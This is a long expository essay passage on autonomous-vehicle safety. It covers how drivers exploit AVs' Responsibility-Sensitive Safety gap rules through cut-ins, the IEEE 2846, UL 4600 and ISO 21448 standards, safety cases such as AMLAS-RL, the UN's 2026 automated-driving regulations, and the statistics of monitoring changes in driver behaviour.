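- $b_{\max}$ is the most that the front car might brake.
- The bracket with a plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with $\rho = 0.5$ s, $a_{\text{accel}} = 2$ m/s², $b_{\min} = 4$ m/s² and $b_{\max} = 8$ m/s². During the response time, the AV covers $10 + 0.25 = 10.25$ m and reaches 21 m/s. It then needs $21^2/8 = 55.1$ m to stop, while the front car needs $20^2/16 = 25$ m. The safe distance is $10.25 + 55.1 - 25 \approx 40.4$ m.

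*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalises a rule for keeping a safe distance in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix continuous motion with decisions. It proves that an autonomous vehicle (AV) obeying the rule never hits the car in front, provided that car doesn't reverse or brake harder than 8 m/s². When the distance between them falls below the safe minimum, the AV must start braking within half a second, at 4 m/s² or more, and continue until the distance is safe again or the AV has stopped. The proof is by induction. The AV starts at a safe distance, and each time the distance becomes unsafe, this response ends the danger without a collision.

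The result depends heavily on the parameters:

| Assumption | Safe distance at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| As above | 40.4 m |
| The front car might brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| The front car might stop dead | 65.4 m |
| The AV itself will brake at 8 m/s² | 12.8 m |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the third assumption would prevent traffic from flowing normally, and they want regulators to set the values. Even the assumption in the first row requires a car to follow 2.0 seconds behind the one ahead, while the automated and ordinary cars that Beigi and colleagues studied on American freeways had a preferred gap of about 1.5 seconds.

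### Cutting into the gap

Suppose a driver in the next lane, also at 20 m/s, moves a 5-metre car into the 40.4 m gap and ends up 20 m ahead of the AV. Under RSS, the driver was in the wrong and should have stopped moving sideways. But if the driver keeps coming, the fifth rule requires the AV to evade the car if it safely can and to restore a safe distance. It may have to break other traffic rules in the process. Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* gives the example of an AV that swerves into the next lane, over a line it shouldn't cross, when an object suddenly appears in its path.

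The AV in this example could brake at 4 m/s² for about 0.9 seconds, slowing to about 16.5 m/s, at which speed the distance is safe. To get back to 20 m/s, it must drop back until it is 40.4 m behind the new car. It ends up 20.4 m further back than before, which delays its passengers by one second. The driver who cut in has gained a place without having to brake, and the gap in front of the AV is again large enough for another driver to do the same.

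The rule handled everything unsafe that happened to the AV, which is why it can be both safe and exploitable. Real cut-ins can be much closer. Alhuraish and colleagues measured a median gap of 7.58 m in front of Waymo's cars, less than half of the about 16 m that these parameters would require at the speeds they recorded.

In *The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow*, Song (2026) models a driver who exploits the fact that an AV always brakes to restore its gap. The simulated driver looks ten seconds ahead and weighs speed against effort and the danger of being close to another car. Because the AV brakes, the danger lasts only a second or two, and the driver accepts a gap of 12 m. A human driver is assumed to hold their speed, so the danger lasts all ten seconds, and the simulated driver wants about 23 m. Song calls the range between these two gaps the exploitation window.

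The window results from what the simulated driver believes about the two kinds of car. Song assumes the driver knows for certain that the AV will yield and believes that a human driver never will. The model therefore shows what people would gain once they had learned this, but not whether they have learned it.

In a simulation of a whole road, these cut-ins reduce capacity from about 1,400 to 1,300 vehicles an hour, or 7%, when half the cars are AVs. The loss peaks at around 45% AVs, when there are many AVs and also many drivers who exploit them. Song assumes that each aggressive cut-in disturbs traffic for 20 seconds, compared with 2 for an ordinary lane change. If the disturbance lasts 5 seconds, the loss is only about 1%. The simulation also exaggerates the window, using gaps of 10 and 30 m instead of the driver model's 12 and 23 m.

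Song suggests that AVs should close up to less than 12 m where cut-ins are common. At 20 m/s, that breaks the RSS rule unless the AV counts on braking about as hard as the car in front. Its brakes may be good enough, but the driver behind the AV then has to stop just as quickly. *Vision Zero* (2019), a follow-up by the Mobileye team, warns that very strong automatic braking can get a car hit from behind. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2019), in *Vision Zero*, therefore want cars to brake early and gently. But gentle braking needs more room, and more room invites more cut-ins. By their formula, which has no response time, a car at 20 m/s needs 34.8 m if its braking builds up by 4 m/s² each second, and 44.3 m if it builds up half as fast. (The braking strengths are the same as before.)

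Another remedy is to contest the gap only when the other driver is likely to give way. *Anti-bullying Adaptive Cruise Control* (2024) describes a system that competes for right of way with cautious drivers and slows early for aggressive ones. In simulation, the system carried less risk than ordinary adaptive cruise control when aggressive drivers cut in, whatever the size of the gap. Competing with cautious drivers may add some risk, according to the paper. The system is also open to bluffing, since drivers only have to look aggressive to be let in.

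### The defenders' reply

RSS's designers considered the problem of timid cars from the start. They required the rules to be useful and rejected the idea that being careful means never affecting anyone else. An AV that waited for a gap big enough for everyone else to continue undisturbed would block traffic, so RSS lets a car without priority merge as long as the car with priority can stop in time.

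Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's co-founder, made the same case in public. The Register's *Mobileye's autonomous cars are heading to California* (2018) describes him showing footage of a Jerusalem road where one lane joins a larger road and then disappears. Drivers there have to push across while others push the opposite way, and a car that isn't assertive gets stuck and holds up everyone behind. The Times of Israel's *The car passing you on a Jerusalem road may be self-driving* quotes him saying that AVs could be extremely safe by driving defensively, "but then we will be completely useless".

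This is a good answer to the objection that RSS cars can't move into a gap, but it doesn't help them keep one. An AV on the ramp may count on the driver behind to brake, but once it is on the motorway, other drivers may move in front of it and count on it to brake.

*Vision Zero* proposes a better solution, which is to put RSS in human-driven cars as well. Using surround-view cameras and a detailed map, the system would stop drivers from cutting in recklessly. If every car complied, crashes caused by driving decisions would become rare. But drivers could switch the system off. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect few to do so, but those few would gain the most from driving among cars that always leave room. Universal compliance is therefore an equilibrium only if something else, such as a fine, outweighs the benefit of cutting in.

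### IEEE 2846

In April 2022, IEEE, the engineers' professional body, published IEEE 2846, a standard for assumptions of this kind. It lists common situations and the assumptions about other road users that a developer's safety model must at least consider in each. It doesn't require RSS or any other particular model. Slides from the working group (IEEE, 2022) define reasonably foreseeable behaviour as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

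Each assumption is a limit on how a road user moves. For a car following another road user, the limit is on how hard the one in front may brake. For a driver behind, the limits are their maximum acceleration, minimum braking and maximum response time. These limits determined whether the AV at the ramp needed 25 m or 1.5 m. At junctions, developers also have to consider that others may break the right-of-way rules or give up their priority.

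The slides give the limits as symbols, so somebody still has to choose the numbers. A review by the working group found that pedestrians at crossings averaged 1.5 to 1.9 m/s, but one group of jaywalkers reached a maximum of 4.6 m/s. Someone standing 3 m from the AV's path would take two seconds to reach it at 1.5 m/s and about 0.65 seconds at 4.6 m/s. An AV that assumes the higher speed has to slow down for many more people who are only standing nearby.

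In January 2022, the working group knew of only two regulations that set such numbers. A United Nations rule for automated lane keeping treated any need to brake harder than 5 m/s² as an emergency. A German rule let developers assume that vehicles ahead brake no harder than 10 m/s².

IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* (2024) gives guidance on choosing and validating values, and on updating them during a scenario to reflect what a particular road user is doing. This updating is different from measuring the values again a year later, when drivers have got used to the cars. Those later measurements are also necessary, because the definition of "reasonably foreseeable" depends on how often people do something. If drivers learn that they can cut in closely on an AV without consequences, a manoeuvre that was too rare to count may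 become reasonably foreseeable.

According to the IEEE working group's page, *WG*, the standard does not cover errors in perception or prediction, and it does not guarantee the overall system's safety in all scenarios.

### Which guarantees survive a change of incentives

A limit on average cost is the least durable guarantee, since it can fail as soon as the mix of drivers changes. A filter or an RSS rule holds as long as others stay within the behaviour it allows for, and a developer can choose how much that depends on other drivers' goodwill. When one car follows another, it takes little extra distance to avoid relying on the lead driver's incentives. Ordinary cars can't brake much harder than 10 m/s², and allowing for the lead car to brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8 adds only 5 m to the safe distance at 20 m/s.

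After a cut-in, the guarantee is weaker. Suppose a driver enters at 20 m/s and immediately brakes at 8 m/s². An AV at the same speed brakes equally hard but responds half a second later, so it travels 10 m before it starts braking. If the driver left less than 10 m, braking alone can't prevent the collision. Under RSS, the AV is still not to blame, however the other driver's incentives change, but this doesn't protect its passengers from the collision.

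At the merge, the AV relies on the driver behind to stop accelerating within a second and brake. Drivers are physically able not to, and would have a reason not to if they learned that AVs back off. To be safe even then, the AV needs the 25 m gap, which never opens at rush hour, and none of these guarantees covers whether the AV ever merges.

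## Safety cases, testing and rules for vehicles among adapting agents

A proof about traffic applies to a particular road only if its assumptions about other drivers hold there, which developers have to show in a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three building blocks of a safety case. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is a trustworthy fact, such as a test result. An argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim.

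A very small safety case for the ramp might look like this:

- Claim: when the AV moves over, the driver behind keeps accelerating for more than a second in fewer than 1 in 1,000 merges.
- Evidence: recordings of 3,000 merges on this ramp in March, in which no driver did so.
- Argument: if the true rate were 1 in 1,000 or higher, 3,000 recordings would contain no such driver less than 5% of the time.

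The arithmetic is right, but it covers only the drivers recorded in March. The claim also assumes that next year's drivers will behave the same way, and the recordings can't support that. Stating this assumption as a separate claim makes the lack of evidence clear. Even a small change in drivers' habits could matter, as it did in the hypothetical merge at the start.

Lee and colleagues explain that in aviation or rail, a safety case stays largely stable until the next design change. They expect this to change with AI, partly because a model's supplier may update it without telling the company that relies on it. The problem at the ramp is different because the AV's maker controls its own model but not the commuters.

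### AMLAS-RL

Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, set out a procedure for building such a case around a policy trained by RL. They adapted it from AMLAS, a method for supervised learning, and call it AMLAS-RL. Their running example is a simulated two-wheeled delivery vehicle that must reach a goal past one obstacle and eight unsafe zones. The procedure has six stages:

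1. Scoping. The team describes the vehicle and its surroundings and sets the safety requirements. The vehicle must reach its goal before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit the obstacle in at most 10% of missions.
2. Safety requirements. The team translates these into terms that RL engineers can use. Here they carry over unchanged, because the policy controls the whole vehicle. The team flags the last two because they pull against reaching the goal.
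3. Data. A learner that generates its own experience has no fixed dataset to inspect, so the team writes plans for training, internal testing and verification. Independent verifiers write the verification plan, and the developers don't get to see it.
4. Learning. The developers choose the reward, train the policy and test it in 1,000 random trials. The vehicle earns reward for getting closer to the goal, with penalties for unsafe zones and a much larger one for a collision.
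5. Verification. The verifiers run 500 random trials and another 250 that start 20 to 30 centimetres from the obstacle. They also use 5,000 trials to build a simplified model of the vehicle's behaviour, from which a program calculates the probability of each outcome.
6. Deployment. The team tests the complete system with the policy inside it and logs the errors.

| | Requirement | Developers' tests | Random verification trials | Trials near the obstacle | Calculated from the model |
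|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal in time | at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | at most 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Hit the obstacle | at most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle did not reach stage 6. Its policy missed two requirements when the vehicle started near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advise returning to stage 3.

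A separate team found a weakness the developers had missed, which counts in the method's favour, but the numbers are less convincing. A policy that truly succeeded in 58% of missions would still score 60% or better in 1,000 trials about one time in ten, and one that truly succeeded in 60% would score 57.6% or worse in 250 trials about one time in four. The team compared an average with the limit of 20 time steps, although the limit applies to each mission and an average can hide some very long stays. The printed formulas also swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so taken literally they require a collision in at least 60% of missions. The results show that the team checked what it meant to check, but a reviewer of a real safety case would have to catch the swap.

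Nothing in the scene reacts to the vehicle, so Imrie and colleagues can write that their simulator captures the scene perfectly. A team could add other drivers to the procedure at stage 1, in the description of the surroundings, and at stage 3, where the simulator has to match the real world and cover enough of it. The team would then take that description as given in every later stage. Under the paper's procedure, a team returns to an earlier stage when the vehicle fails a requirement. If the vehicle keeps passing its tests, nothing prompts the team to check whether drivers still behave as described.

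### UL 4600 and ISO 21448

UL 4600, an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, deals more directly with traffic. Much of it lists topics that a developer must either cover or justify leaving out, including interactions with other road users, even those who break the rules. The standard also requires safety performance indicators, which measure whether claims in the safety case still hold once the vehicle is in use.

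ISO 21448 addresses the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It covers hazards that arise without any fault, such as the ramp collision in the first section, in which every sensor worked. Developers sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known, then try to shrink the hazardous groups, especially the unknown one. Another road user's behavior can be part of a hazardous scenario. The standard also includes monitoring in the field.

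A scenario can move from one group to another as drivers learn, even if the car stays the same. The commuter in that ramp collision became a hazard only when the AV's maker released a firmer version. Both standards give a developer a place to record this, but no way to forecast which habits will change or how fast.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles. There are two texts, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185, because they belong to two treaties with different members. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* lists the main duties. A manufacturer must:

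- run a safety management system that covers the vehicle's whole life and submit it to audit
- show that its test environments, including simulators, are credible
- demonstrate that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk
- monitor and report how the vehicles perform once they are on the road
- record safety-relevant data.

Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the demonstration takes the form of a safety case, made up of claims, arguments and evidence, which an authority reviews. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-fail tests, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*. This is probably the right choice for adapting agents, because a safety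 case can at least include a claim about how drivers will change, while the drivers in a fixed test stay the same.

The vehicle must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. A proposed note in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes this as a general concept. It leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply it and does not presume that any one approach is better. The comparison becomes harder to make if other drivers learn that AVs always back off, because an AV on the ramp then faces behavior that a careful human there would not. The AV could match that person's skill and still have more collisions, or match their collision rate only by being more cautious.

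A separate clause covers unreasonable disruption of traffic. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises guidance on the clause that the UK proposed in April 2026. Under the proposal, normal interaction that makes others adjust their speed does not breach the clause. The examples are joining from an on-ramp, slowing for traffic lights and waiting at an unprotected turn. An AV may therefore merge in a way that makes the driver behind slow down, and it may also wait, at least at turns. The summary doesn't specify when a car that keeps waiting on a ramp becomes an unreasonable disruption.

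The adopted texts leave much about learning and updates for later. GlobalAutoRegs lists second-phase work items that include "software parameter adaptation", thresholds for system updates, and end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from perception to decisions. Draft proposals are due by January 2029. Japan has pointed out that end-to-end systems make it hard to trace the cause of an accident, which would also make it hard to tell whether a car or the drivers around it had changed.

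In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed regulating how companies manage their AI, so that each model update would not need a new approval. The proposal would leave more of the checking to the company at a delicate time, when drivers used to the old driving policy first encounter the new one.

Japan also wants AVs to carry front and rear marker lamps that stay lit while the car drives itself. About 70% of people surveyed in Japan, the UK, the US and Germany favoured some outward sign of this kind. The lamps would help the police and reassure pedestrians. But they would also make every AV easy to tell from other cars, and in the chicken model this helps people exploit AVs. Before the forum decides, someone should repeat the disguised-Cadillac experiment with lamps in a city with many robotaxis.

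### When the rules take effect, and where

UN News expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. January is more plausible for Regulation No. 185, since countries normally have six months to object to a new UN regulation. The global technical regulation is not binding in a country until that country puts it into national law.

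The US belongs only to the treaty behind the technical regulation. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each member of that treaty is expected to start a national process after adoption, but may decline to incorporate the rules if it explains why in writing. American robotaxi companies therefore have no federal duty under the UN rules to submit a safety case. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases, and is taking comments until 31 July 2027.

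The EU and the UK belong to both treaties, and both supported the rules. The EU has had its own approval procedure for fully automated vehicles since 2022, under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*. China, like the US, has joined only the treaty behind the technical regulation, but it has moved faster than the US. It published a mandatory national standard on 30 July 2026. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the standard will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. China's representative had told the UN working party in January that the national rule builds on the draft technical regulation and adds more detailed provisions.

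The guidance on interpreting both texts isn't final. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a version went to the forum in November 2026, with adoption planned for March 2027. The second-phase group first meets from 7 to 11 December, and its agenda includes interactions with other road users.

### Building the argument for drivers who learn

A manufacturer could satisfy these rules and also make an explicit argument about adaptation. The argument would start with a list of the car's assumptions about other road users. IEEE 2846 already names the kinds of assumption to consider, but each entry should also have a date, the incentive for breaking the assumption, and the consequence if it fails. For the ramp, the entry might record that the driver behind stops accelerating within a second, as measured in March. A driver who continues accelerating keeps a place in the queue and loses nothing as long as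 the AV backs off. If the assumption fails, the gap can shrink by 25 m instead of 1.5 m. Any such list is limited because developers can include only the motives they think of.

The car then has to drive among many kinds of traffic that react to it. BehaviorBench provides such a test, but its drivers don't learn from one scene to the next. Formal frameworks for scenario testing also have narrow scopes. The one in BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems* covers only limited-access highways and excludes misuse and the efficiency of traffic flow, so a car could do well in it even if every other driver cut in front of it.

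A developer should therefore also search for agents that make the policy fail. In adaptive stress testing, which researchers first developed for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, a program learns to control the surroundings and earns reward for causing a failure through reasonably likely events. This finds failures caused by sabotage or bad luck. To find drivers who would exploit the policy for their own gain, the developer could keep training simulated traffic around a frozen policy, an experiment missing from the self-play research. The simulated drivers would earn reward for saving time and lose it for their own crashes. The experiment would show how much people can gain at the AV's expense and how many collisions follow. The results would depend heavily on the crash penalty, and drivers with the three-second penalty that Soni and Fox inferred for pedestrians would behave quite unlike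 anyone on a motorway. An exploit may also exist even if the search doesn't find one.

Revalidation has to follow any important change in the software or in drivers' habits. Companies such as Waymo already have procedures for software changes. Lee and colleagues want to link the claims in a safety case to live measurements, so that new data could lead a team to reopen a claim between releases. The team could use the dated list of assumptions to find the claims that depend on a changed habit and recheck only those.

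Releasing a new version to a few cars first, a common precaution with software, can't show how other drivers will behave after every car has driven the new way for a year. If 5% of a fleet drives more assertively but looks the same as the rest, other drivers keep the habits that suit the other 95%. The trial therefore measures only how the new version performs among people who are used to the old one.

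Cars from different companies also need to be tested together before they meet on public roads. The nearest existing practice is the interoperability event, where manufacturers bring their equipment together and check that it exchanges messages correctly. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, runs these events for vehicle radios. They test whether two cars can understand each other's messages, but not whether one will yield to the other. To test driving policies, a neutral laboratory could run each company's software as a sealed program in a shared simulator, so that no company had to reveal its software.

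The number of combinations is inconvenient but manageable. If five companies each have three versions on the road, there are 90 pairings between companies, and every new release adds 12. Assigning responsibility is harder. An authority approves one manufacturer's system at a time, and no single party may be responsible for a standoff or collision between two approved systems. The UN has set up a task force on exchanging information about scenarios, which could at least let one company test its cars against situations that another company's cars have encountered.

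### How many cut-ins it takes to detect a change

The last part of the argument is a measurement that shows when drivers have changed. Cut-ins are a good candidate because they are far more common than crashes. A study that the European Commission presented in October, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, supports measuring the distance to the car in front. It used recordings of human driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, this distance correctly identified the crash 88% of the time, compared with 83% for time to collision.

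Suppose that 10% of the drivers who cut in front of an AV leave less than 5 metres. (Alhuraish and colleagues found 9.1% in Waymo's recordings.) The operator compares one period with the next and wants to notice if the share rises by a tenth, to 11%. The number of cut-ins it needs in each period is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\ \bar p\,(1-\bar p)}{(p_1 - p_0)^2}$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the old and new shares and $\bar p$ is their average. The two $z$ values set how reliable the test is. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real rise, they are 1.645 and 0.842. With $p_0 = 0.10$ and $p_1 = 0.11$, the top of the fraction is $2 \times 6.185 \times 0.105 \times 0.895 \approx 1.16$ and the bottom is 0.0001, so $n$ is about 11,600.

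| Share of cut-ins under 5 m rises from 10% to | Cut-ins needed in each period | Time needed at 20 cut-ins a day |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 11,600 | 19 months |
| 12% | 3,000 | 5 months |
| 15% | 540 | 4 weeks |
| 20% | 160 | 8 days |

A fleet can record this many cut-ins quickly. The 706 cut-ins in the Waymo recordings came from about 65 hours of driving, or 11 an hour. At that rate, 250 cars would collect 11,600 in less than five hours of driving each. Ordinary traffic may well have fewer cut-ins than these recordings, which were published for research on interaction.

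At a single ramp with 20 cut-ins a day, the rate in the last column, a 10% rise takes 19 months to detect, and the software will have changed several times by then. Pooling data from all the ramps in a city is faster, but it dilutes the evidence of a habit that has spread at only one of them. Testing 100 ramps separately produces about five false alarms per round.

The formula also assumes that cut-ins are independent, but the same commuters cut in repeatedly. If each driver appears 20 times, and the correlation between one driver's cut-ins is 0.1, the operator needs 2.9 times as many cut-ins, or about 34,000. A rise may also have a cause unrelated to AVs, such as roadworks that reduce the space between vehicles. Tracking cut-ins in front of human drivers on the same road would help to rule this out, but would also roughly double the number of cut-ins needed. Operators can therefore use this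 kind of monitoring to detect a large local change within weeks and a small citywide change within days. A small local change will take much longer to detect, even though the habit may start at a single ramp.

### Whether monitoring is enough on its own

A manufacturer could reasonably object that most of this is unnecessary. Nobody can predict how people will adapt, the UN rules already require monitoring, and a robotaxi company can update its software within weeks of seeing a problem. Waymo reports far fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers have, over 271 million miles in which the people around its cars had the chance to learn how the cars behave.

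Simulated exploiters can show that an exploit exists, but the objection is right that they can't predict whether people will find it or how long that will take. Companies can learn this only from real traffic, so a company that had to choose between monitoring and simulated exploiters should choose monitoring.

But the result depends on what the company counts. Teoh and colleagues put Waymo's rate at 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles. By the same kind of calculation, detecting a 10% rise in that rate takes about 1,300 crashes in each period, or a billion miles before the change and another billion after it. Crash reports would therefore reveal a modest change in drivers' behaviour years too late, if at all. Counting events such as short-gap cut-ins would reveal it much sooner, but someone has to choose those events in advance, using the list of assumptions to identify which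 habits the company's safety depends on.

Waymo's school-bus violations continued after its update and recall, which shows another limit. The fault was in how the cars behaved, and that should be easier to spot and correct than a change in how thousands of other people behave.

The operator also has to decide how to respond to an alarm. If drivers have learned to close the gap, it must choose between a firmer policy and a gentler one, and both have drawbacks in the chicken model. An operator under pressure to keep trip times down is in a poor position to make that choice after an alarm, but the safety case can set the response beforehand. For example, it might state that if the share of short-gap cut-ins at a ramp exceeds 15%, the cars will take another route until the operator has retested the merge with drivers who behave that way.
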